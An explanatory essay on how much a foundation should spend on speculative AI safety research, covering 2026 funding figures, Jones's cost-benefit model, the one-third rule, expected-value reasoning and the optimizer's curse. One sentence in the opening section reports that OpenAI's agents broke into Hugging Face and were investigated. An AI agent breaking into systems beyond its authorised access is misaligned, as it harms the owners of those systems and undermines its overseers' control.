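# How much to fund speculative AI safety research when payoffs are uncertain and long delayed

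## What speculative AI safety research is and who pays for it

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Some of this work is useful within weeks. For example, a team tests a new model and finds a request that makes it misbehave, and the company fixes the fault. Speculative AI safety research has a low chance of success, would matter a great deal if it succeeded, and takes years to evaluate.

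Like a lottery ticket, speculative AI safety research offers a small chance of a large payoff, but the result can take years to learn. A foundation that pays for a mathematical theory of AI may have to set its next five budgets without knowing whether the theory was any good.

Some researchers develop mathematical theories of agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. They try to work out what kind of goal would leave a very capable agent willing to let people correct it or switch it off, a property called corrigibility. A small fund for corrigibility research awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funding in the field. A good theory would give developers something to aim at before they build a system too capable to correct, but the theorems might describe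 idealised agents that resemble nothing anyone builds.

Proofs about learned systems are another example. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a modern AI model until its outputs score well, so nobody writes the rules the model follows. Testers can try the model on many inputs, but a proof would cover every input of a stated kind, including those no tester thought of. Someone would first have to express a property like "does not deceive its users" in mathematics, which may be harder than proving it.

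OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives one reason to pay for speculative research when testing gives answers now: some research "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". The same piece announced a $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project, a British-run research fund whose topics include computational complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. Funding such research is a kind of insurance, and the chance of success is low partly because the research has to be needed as well as work.

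Near-term work is quite different. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits per project for safety studies of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from the evaluation group METR, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. A joint report followed.

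What counts as speculative changes over time, though. Redwood itself began as an early bet by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described the original case for AI safety as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He now thinks those early bets look prescient, but his own organisation made them, and one success is little evidence of how many other bets failed.

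### Value, returns and kinds of grant

Berger's sentence is an argument from expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an imaginary foundation, the example funder, has $500 million for AI safety. It can spend $2 million on a theory project with one chance in 200 of a result worth $1 billion to the world, and otherwise nothing. The expected value is $1 billion divided by 200, or $5 million. For the same $2 million, it could fund model testing with a 90 percent chance of a result worth $4 million, which has an expected value of $3.6 million. The theory project has the higher expected value, even though it will almost certainly fail. These numbers are invented, and a real funder would have to estimate its own.

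The example funder also needs to distinguish average from marginal returns. If a field spends $100 million and produces $1 billion of value, its average return is $10 per dollar. But funders tend to pick the best projects first, so the next $10 million might buy work worth only $15 million. The marginal return, the good done by the next dollar, would then be $1.50, and a funder deciding whether to add money should use that figure. Past successes such as Redwood are mostly evidence about the average return. Coefficient Giving gives a hint about the marginal return in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post, where it says it expects to "keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones". So its bar for funding is well above zero, at least as Coefficient sees it.

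Grants come in two broad forms. A person grant gives a researcher or team money to use as they judge best, usually for several years. A project grant pays for a stated piece of work with agreed outputs. The Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund, which the investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026 with €50 million, makes grants that are close to person grants. Manifund describes the fund as supporting people rather than set projects, though applicants still send a short proposal with a CV. The Alignment Project makes project grants, typically £50,000 to £1 million for each piece of research.

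### The money in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. By its own count it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

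These figures are commitments, and several of the largest cover two or three years, so part of the $1 billion committed in 2026 will pay for research in later years. Coefficient Giving also does not separate speculative research from the rest. The table below uses Coefficient Giving's figures for its own row and Manifund's figures, as of November 1, 2026, for the other rows.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the 2026 figure is |
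|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Own count of commitments, some multi-year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; no published list of safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target from a hiring page since removed; mostly advice to other donors, so overlap is likely |
| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M | Ceiling for all its causes, animal welfare included |
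| Astralis Foundation | unpublished | $100M | Target; over $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Forecast for a first round that pools other funders' money |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication to Manifund; another Manifund estimate is $25M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate; no published award totals |
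| BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | about $7M | $33M | Part extrapolation; Coefficient also funds BlueDot |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, but about $650 million of that comes from targets, ceilings and estimates in the rows for the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. Some dollars are also counted twice, because Coefficient gives to BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes grants through Manifund. Manifund thinks the double counting doesn't change the overall picture much, which seems right for the total.

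The 2025 column is uncertain too. Manifund's own 2025 figure for Coefficient is $409 million. It differs from the $351 million because it adds up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, which don't cover the same scope. Those lists also leave out some of Coefficient's biggest recent grants.

The table overstates how many independent funders a researcher can turn to, because some donors' money is behind more than one row. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, nearly half, and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn supplied the rest. Both men also put money into Lightcone Commons.

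The example funder would rank second in the table if it spent its $500 million in one year. If it spent $50 million a year for ten years, it would rank between the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons.

Government and company funding is harder to count. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the Alignment Project, which totals more than £27 million. That total includes $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) from OpenAI and contributions from Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, so adding it to the table would count some of the money twice. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model), control and robustness.

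Company announcements need to be sorted by what they fund. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This is useful, but it does not cover researchers' salaries. OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026) may be well spent, but it goes to tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services, not to alignment research.

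The largest unknown is how much AI companies spend on safety in-house. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and safety research but gives no figure. It also says that responsible development needs safety work to be tightly integrated with building and deploying models. If its own work is that integrated, the company itself might struggle to calculate how much it spends on safety.

### The expected wave of AI wealth

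All of these sums could soon look small. In May 2026 Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated how much charitable money OpenAI and Anthropic would create as their shares became possible to sell. The arithmetic is simple:

- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds 26 percent of a company then worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth. With about 13 percent of a company worth $900 billion, that makes roughly $90 billion.
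- Anthropic's employees, whose gifts the company matches, add perhaps $60 billion.

The total is $370 billion, so spending 10 percent of it a year would give $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15 percent a year, the figure would be around $100 billion. For comparison, charitable giving in the United States totals about $600 billion a year. Ransohoff's range of $37 billion to $100 billion covers all causes, from malaria to the arts. It is an estimate of what donors might intend to spend, and Ransohoff says actual spending could be much lower.

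How much lower is in dispute. Berger finds the estimate reasonable as an order of magnitude, but in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation from July 2026, he stressed that the estimate depends on the valuations of two volatile companies. At the same event, the political theorist Rob Reich said that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave away only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4–6 billion a year. The two rates aren't quite comparable, since Reich's describes giving by wealthy people and Ransohoff's 10 percent describes spending from money already set aside for charity. Reich's rate fits the Anthropic shareholders better than a foundation. Still, pledged money can go unspent for a long time. Reich worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and have no annual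 payout requirement. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average, and Reich answered that some accounts nonetheless pay out almost nothing.

Expected funding has fallen short before. The essay *What if the third wave is a puddle* describes how effective altruists, members of a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, planned "megaprojects" around the expected profits of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but very little of that money arrived.

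Little of the new wealth is committed to safety so far. Roughly half of the expected money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which also has other priorities. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), a tax filing obtained by *The New York Times* valued the foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and the foundation gave away about $41 million that year. Its giving was about 0.025% of its holdings.

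The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since sped up. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the following year, mainly for health research and for softening AI's effects on jobs and mental health (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). By December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). But more than $125 million of its grants support health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*), and another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits. Safety falls under a programme called AI resilience, which has four starting areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models (OpenAI Foundation, *Resilience in the age of AI*). Speculative research would be some fraction of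 the work on model safety.

The Anthropic half has no plan because it has no single owner. Berger told Smith that its donors are individuals and that he has little idea how much of their money Coefficient will end up handling. He does expect historically large increases in giving to AI safety. Even a small share of the money would be enough to produce them. One percent of $37 billion is $370 million a year, more than Coefficient committed to safety in 2025. TNW points out that if AI share prices fall, the budget for scrutinising AI companies will fall too, even if the risk does not.

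### Size, timing and form

The example funder has to decide how much of its $500 million should go to speculative research, how quickly to spend it, and what kind of grants to make. Each decision needs its own argument, but people often treat them as one. Someone persuaded that the research deserves $100 million may assume that the money should go out next year, to whichever projects are ready, without considering whether to spend it more slowly or to fund people instead of projects.

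Beckers's fund shows that a funder can choose the total, the schedule and the type of grant largely independently. The fund totals €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year, with a preference for funding people. Beckers could have kept the same total and schedule but paid for one-year university projects, as AI Forge does, or kept the preference for people and spent everything by 2028. The choices do constrain one another a little, since a five-year grant to a person ties up money that the funder might later want for something else.

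## Estimating what the research is worth

To decide how much of its $500 million should go to speculative research, the example funder needs to estimate what a lower risk from AI is worth. Economists usually price small changes in the risk of death by looking at, for example, how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. That $10 million is the "value of a statistical life", and US agencies use roughly this figure when they set safety rules.

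In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimates the value of avoiding human extinction from AI. The paper starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed around 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. But $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, and spending might remove only a little of it.

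### Jones's model

The model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period of T years, and whoever survives it enjoys the rest of their life. It makes sense to keep spending until the last dollar costs as much enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Here c is consumption and x is spending on the risk. δ(x) is the probability of extinction at that level of spending, so −δ′(x) is how far one more dollar lowers it. V is the value of the rest of life, β discounts it because it comes later, and u′(c) is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. Multiply both sides by x, divide by u′(c) × c, and the condition becomes one about s, the share of GDP to spend:

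s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth around 180 years. For a quick estimate, Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, both of which he considers low, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent of GDP. An elasticity of 0.01 looks modest, since doubling the spending would only lower a 1 percent risk to about 0.993 percent.

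The elasticity and the risk both change as spending grows, so the full model needs a formula for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk is δ₀ with no spending, and spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. N is the population, and α is how effective the spending is. Because α is hard to picture, Jones sets it through ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. At baseline, the risk is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent.

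The table gives Jones's baseline values, the ranges in his simulations, and the best share of GDP to spend each year when only one value changes.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range simulated | Best share of GDP if changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀, risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% | 8.3% if 0.5%; 23.2% if 2% |
| φ, removable fraction of the risk | 0.5 | 0–1 | 5.9% if 0.2; 20.8% if 0.8 |
| ξ, effect of a year's GDP | 0.5 | 0–0.99 | 7.2% if 0.2; 12.5% if 0.8 |
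| Value of a life | $10M | $5M–$15M | 8.3% if $5M; 20.2% if $15M |
| T, years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 | 16.9% if 5; 10.2% if 20 |
| Future generations | Not counted | Not counted | 29.5% if one generation counts |

With every value at baseline, the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. In the row for ξ, the best share is lower than this whether spending works worse or better than at baseline, because the country has less reason to spend if spending works badly and needs less of it if it works very well.

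Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each value at random from its range. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent, so it was positive but below 1 percent in only about 2 percent of runs. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, and the proportion of runs where the best share was zero fell to 13 percent.

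Zero is the best answer when even the first dollar is a bad buy, which in Jones's approximation happens when

ξT × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the value of the lives that would be lost to the removable part of the risk, as a share of a year's GDP. A 40-year-old who faces the risk in ten years has fewer years left to lose, so Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption instead of 180. If half of a 1 percent risk is removable, willingness to pay is 0.005 × 120 = 0.6. With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1. If spending a year's GDP removed a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. With ξ still at 0.5 but a starting risk of 0.1 percent, the left side would be 0.3.

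### Testing the model

The baseline result seems inconsistent with the figure Jones starts from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 per person. At $10 million a life, removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth $100,000 per person. This spending removes only a third of the risk, which is worth about $33,000 per person.

The cause appears to be mismatched units. In the calculation of how much risk the spending removes, an income of 1 stands for the whole ten-year period. In the value of a life, set at 120 or 180, it stands for a single year. This overstates the value of a life tenfold relative to the spending. If both use annual income, T drops out of the condition for zero spending, and the baseline gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The best budget on Jones's own baseline assumptions would then be zero. The result of the quick calculation would also fall, from 1.8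 percent of GDP to about 0.18 percent if the spending lasts ten years. That is still around $56 billion a year, about 30 times the roughly $1.85 billion that the main funders expected to commit in 2026.

AI safety may still deserve money. A starting risk of 5 percent, which is at the low end of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, would raise the 0.3 to 1.5 and make spending worthwhile again. The baseline also rests on a very pessimistic assumption, that spending a full year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. The first few billion dollars, spent on the best projects, would presumably remove much more risk per dollar. The result depends heavily on how much spending reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

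Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made the same complaint in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He rewrote Jones's quick calculation on a slide and put "??" above the step where the elasticity becomes 0.01. He argued that the nature of the investment is less clear with AI than it was with Covid, when people knew what they were paying for. He still admired the paper, and twice in his slides he urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

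Some of Lashkari's other objections matter less for Jones's conclusion. He listed biases that could distort the survey of AI researchers, such as the framing of its questions, and quoted critics who think its organisers wanted alarming answers. But Jones's baseline risk of 1 percent is already far below the survey's medians of 5 and 10 percent. Lashkari also asked whether people should average over probabilities that nobody knows, since they might prefer to prepare for the worst case. That could raise or lower the budget, because the worst case might be a high risk or safety spending that achieves nothing.

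His point about what counts as mitigation is more serious for a research funder. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI, so it is hard to treat safety spending as a separate item. Jones's total covers anything that lowers the risk. In his August 2025 slides, he suggests slowing development down or keeping to narrow systems, such as those for medical research. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next, supposes that the money would also pay for lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. Monitoring reduces risk too, but it is an operating cost. It uses a good deal of computing power at OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

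Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, but that total includes treaties and slower development as well as research. DT Next compares a similar figure with an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on existential risk from AI in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall in research because Jones's total covers more than research and the $100 million, which comes from grant databases, leaves out what companies spend in-house.

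Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compared the value of life Jones uses with what governments spend on asteroid defence. An asteroid could also kill everyone, and deflecting one protects every country, whoever pays. Chevalier guessed that American planetary defence had halved the risk of a devastating strike for $3 billion, a generous estimate of the spending. Over ten years that saves about 4,100 American lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of Jones's figure. Spending may be this low because people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or because they are bad at judging tiny risks. Governments may also be waiting for someone else to pay. If free-riding is the reason, the case for a foundation to fund the work is stronger, because the benefit is as large as Jones supposes and governments have not paid for it.

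### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley show that an ordinary cost-benefit test already supports much more spending to reduce extinction risk. Many arguments for reducing that risk rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need this premise. They also argue that it would justify too much. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule cuts in risk, and voters would not accept that.

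They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they project would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. By a global catastrophe they mean one that kills at least 5 billion people. The sum then runs as follows:

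- With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

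The package's benefits exceed its $400 billion cost. This holds even if only people alive today count, since they receive about 80 percent of the benefits, or $517 billion. Most of the assumptions behind these figures make the package look less worthwhile. Under the assumptions the authors consider more reasonable, including a 0.5 point cut in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

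The 0.1 points are again an assumption. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds consistent with what we know, and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, which may be right, but they offer no measurement. AI safety and governance are also a small part of the package, receiving up to $10 billion, while biological defences take most of the money. Still, if a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, that $10 billion would pay for itself by cutting the risk by about 0.0015 points, or roughly one chance in 65,000.

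A private foundation doesn't answer to voters, so the example funder could count future generations. But it can justify spending something by counting only people alive today, unless the research is close to useless.

### The one-third rule

Another way to set a budget is to give safety a fixed share of AI research spending, without estimating what the research is worth. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in *Science* in 2024, called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use.

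Bengio and colleagues argued that safety problems are unlikely to solve themselves as systems get more capable, and that companies cannot solve them just by training bigger models. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They also thought that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. These are good reasons to spend more than companies did in 2023, but they don't show why the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half. The only argument for a third is that it would make safety funding comparable to capabilities funding. They didn't estimate what the money would achieve.

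At least one leading company uses well under a third of its AI research computing power for safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's estimate for a single week in 2026. Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less computing power than training does, so the 6 percent understates its total effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A company could in principle meet the one-third rule for staff while falling far short of it for computing power.

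Dollar figures show the scale of the rule. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year in late 2026. Suppose half of that goes to research and development. A third of that $20 billion would be about $6.7 billion a year, and 6 percent would be $1.2 billion. The example funder's entire $500 million would cover the difference for about five weeks.

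The debate has since moved from research budgets to computing power. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence. In November 2026, the LessWrong user ptd (2026) proposed devoting a quarter of computing power to safety once models reach a set score on an index of AI capabilities, in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. The comparison has some merit because the nuclear industry had to work out what safety costs, but engineers know far more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about how advanced AI fails. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power used for capabilities research. In its example, that research drops from 66 percent of a company's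 computing power to 20 percent, and about half goes to serving customers.

Justifying a particular share for safety research requires estimating what the extra work would achieve. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, attempts this with a model in which a company starts with 5 percent of its computing power in safety research. Shifting more computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent in one scenario and from 75 to 51 percent in another. Gan describes these as results of a scenario built from risk judgments. Like Jones's results, they depend on an assumed link between safety research and risk.

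A foundation can't work out how much to spend on speculative research from any of these shares. It has no capabilities budget to take a third of, and the work Bengio and colleagues had in mind ranges from reducing bias to testing for dangerous abilities, with speculative theory as a small part.

### Valuing one programme

The example funder can apply the same method to a single proposal. Suppose a team asks for $20 million to develop a theory of corrigibility. The funder gives it a 2 percent chance of success and thinks success would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The expected cut is 2 percent of 0.1 points, or 0.002 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, that is an expected 6,800 lives saved. At $10 million each, they are worth $68 billion, or 3,400 times the cost.

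Almost all of that ratio comes from the two guesses about effectiveness. At Jones's baseline, where spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, the same $20 million would buy less than $10 million of benefit, so the funder should turn the team down. Both calculations value a life at $10 million, but they differ by a factor of several thousand in how much risk they assume a dollar removes. That difference doesn't include any doubt about whether a person can tell a 2 percent chance from a 0.02 percent one.

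Even if the guesses are right, $68 billion is only the most that Americans should pay for this chance of success. If $20 million is enough to hire everyone who can do the work, paying the team $1 billion would be a waste, although the benefit would still be 68 times the cost. Similarly, Gordon and Loeb showed that, under fairly broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on computer security never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The best amount is often far lower, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. Nobody has shown that AI risk meets those assumptions, so we can't apply the 37 percent limit itself to AI safety research.

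The ratio also can't hold for every programme at once. If each $20 million cut the risk by 0.002 percentage points, the $1.85 billion expected from the main funders in 2026 would cut it by 0.185 points, and six years of such spending would more than eliminate a 1 percent risk. Each success also reduces the value of the next. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with two defences against engineered pathogens, each of which would halve a 1 percent risk. Whichever comes first removes 0.5 points, and the second removes only 0.25.

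These ratios can be too uncertain to rank proposals, even when one seems comfortably ahead. Suppose a second team wants $20 million for interpretability research, with a 5 percent chance of cutting the risk by 0.03 points. The expected benefit is $51 billion, or 2,550 times the cost, which puts the corrigibility team well ahead. But if the second team's chance is really 7 percent, its ratio is 3,570 and it ranks first. No reviewer can reliably distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 7 percent chance on a question like this.

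High ratios of benefit to cost are also less unusual than they look. A comment on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* points out that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000. At $10 million a life, their work is worth 2,000 times its cost, and the evidence for it is much better. If the funder counts only American lives, the corrigibility programme's ratio is 1.7 times theirs, and it would fall below theirs if the programme's chance of success were 1 percent instead of 2. If the funder counts all 8 billion people whom extinction would kill, the programme's ratio is about 40 times theirs. The choice of whose lives to count changes the comparison far more than anything the funder could learn from the team's proposal.

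## Deciding how far to trust a small chance of a large payoff

The corrigibility programme looked worth 3,400 times its cost, but it had a 98 percent chance of failing. Some funders accept such odds. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Coefficient Giving, described its approach as "hits-based giving", in which most grants can fail as long as a few succeed hugely. He considered a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths just as promising as the certainty of preventing 500.

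Venture capital works similarly, with a handful of companies earning most of the profits. Karnofsky's examples from philanthropy included the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. A funder that insisted on strong evidence or expert agreement would miss many projects like these, because ideas with that much support usually have other backers. But Karnofsky picked successes, so his examples are limited as evidence in the same way as Coefficient's early bet on Redwood.

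Karnofsky had earlier warned against trusting the numbers behind such bets. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written while he was at the charity evaluator GiveWell, he objected to multiplying several rough guesses together and treating the result as the expected value. He compared this to choosing a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

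The two positions are compatible. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded Anthropic, commented that expected value is fine as a goal but explicit calculations of it tend to mislead because they are too hard to get right.

### The optimizer's curse

A funder that picks the proposal with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if its estimates are no more likely to be too high than too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, because picking the highest estimate tends to select one with a large upward error.

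The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, but not by as much as the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper gives an average shortfall of 0.54 for the best-looking option when the true values are 1 apart, up from the 0.22 first reported. The best-looking option is also the wrong choice 27 percent of the time.

Estimates for speculative AI safety research have much larger errors. Suppose they are typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If 16 teams apply and every programme is worth exactly what it costs, the best-looking one will typically seem worth about 3,400 times its cost. So a funder that found the corrigibility programme by choosing the best-looking of 16 proposals could have got that ratio from estimation error alone.

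In *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that picking the proposal with the highest estimate leads a funder to expect too much from it, but isn't necessarily a bad choice. If every estimate is equally rough and the funder knew nothing beforehand that distinguished the proposals, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The funder can go wrong when it compares a rough estimate with a reliable one, or with the minimum return it will accept.

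### Correcting the 3,400

GiveWell's remedy is to average the estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected of such a programme before seeing any estimate. Each gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance (the standard deviation squared), so a rougher estimate counts for less.

Values per dollar can differ by factors of thousands, so base-10 logarithms are easier to work with. On this scale, 0 means a programme is worth exactly its cost, 1 means it is worth ten times its cost, and 3.531 means 3,400 times. Suppose the example funder's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of programmes are worth between 0.1 and 10 times their cost. The error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 2, which corresponds to the earlier factor of 100.

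- The weight on the estimate is (1/4) ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.2.
- The corrected value is 0.2 × 3.531 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.706.
- The median is 10^0.706, or about 5 times the cost.
- The remaining variance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.8.
- The mean is 10^(0.706 + 0.8 × 2.303/2), or about 42 times the cost. (2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10.)

The mean is higher than the median because a true ratio ten times higher than the median adds more than one ten times lower takes away. If the ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 50, the midpoint on the log scale is 5, but the average is about 25. In the funder's case, half of the mean comes from the 2 percent of cases in which the programme is worth more than about 350 times its cost.

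The funder should use the mean to choose between programmes, because the funder wants to do as much good as possible in total, and that total includes the rare excellent programme. The median is useful as a warning that a programme is probably much less valuable than its mean. However, the mean depends heavily on how wide a spread the funder assumes, as the table shows for the same estimate of 3,400.

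| Spread of the prior | Error in the estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 58 | 220 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 42 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.3 | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | 58 | 11,700 |

In the last row, the "corrected" mean is higher than the original estimate. A funder with that prior thinks enormously valuable programmes are fairly common, so it gives a lot of weight to the chance that 3,400 is too low. A sensible check is to see how much of the mean remains without the ratios the funder finds hard to believe. If it ignores every ratio above 350, the mean falls from 42 to 21.

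The correction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the ratio of 2,000 for global health charities is typically wrong by only a factor of 2. With the same prior, its corrected mean is about 1,300, far above the corrigibility programme's 42. But perhaps the two shouldn't have the same prior. If the funder already believed that a typical programme to reduce extinction risk was worth 100 times its cost, the corrigibility programme's corrected mean would be about 1,700, and it would rank higher again. Much of the disagreement between supporters of speculative research and supporters of proven charities is probably about this prior, and neither side has a good record of past programmes to settle it.

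### Fanaticism

If rare cases can supply half of the mean payoff, a large enough prize can supply nearly all of it. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble with that chance of winning better than the sure gain.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates the view with a donor who has $2,000. The money could certainly prevent one death from malaria. It could also pay for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might one day support infinitely many happy lives. The chance of success might be 1 in 10^100. Expected value favours the research, and Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong at first. He replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent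 chance of a catastrophic loss.

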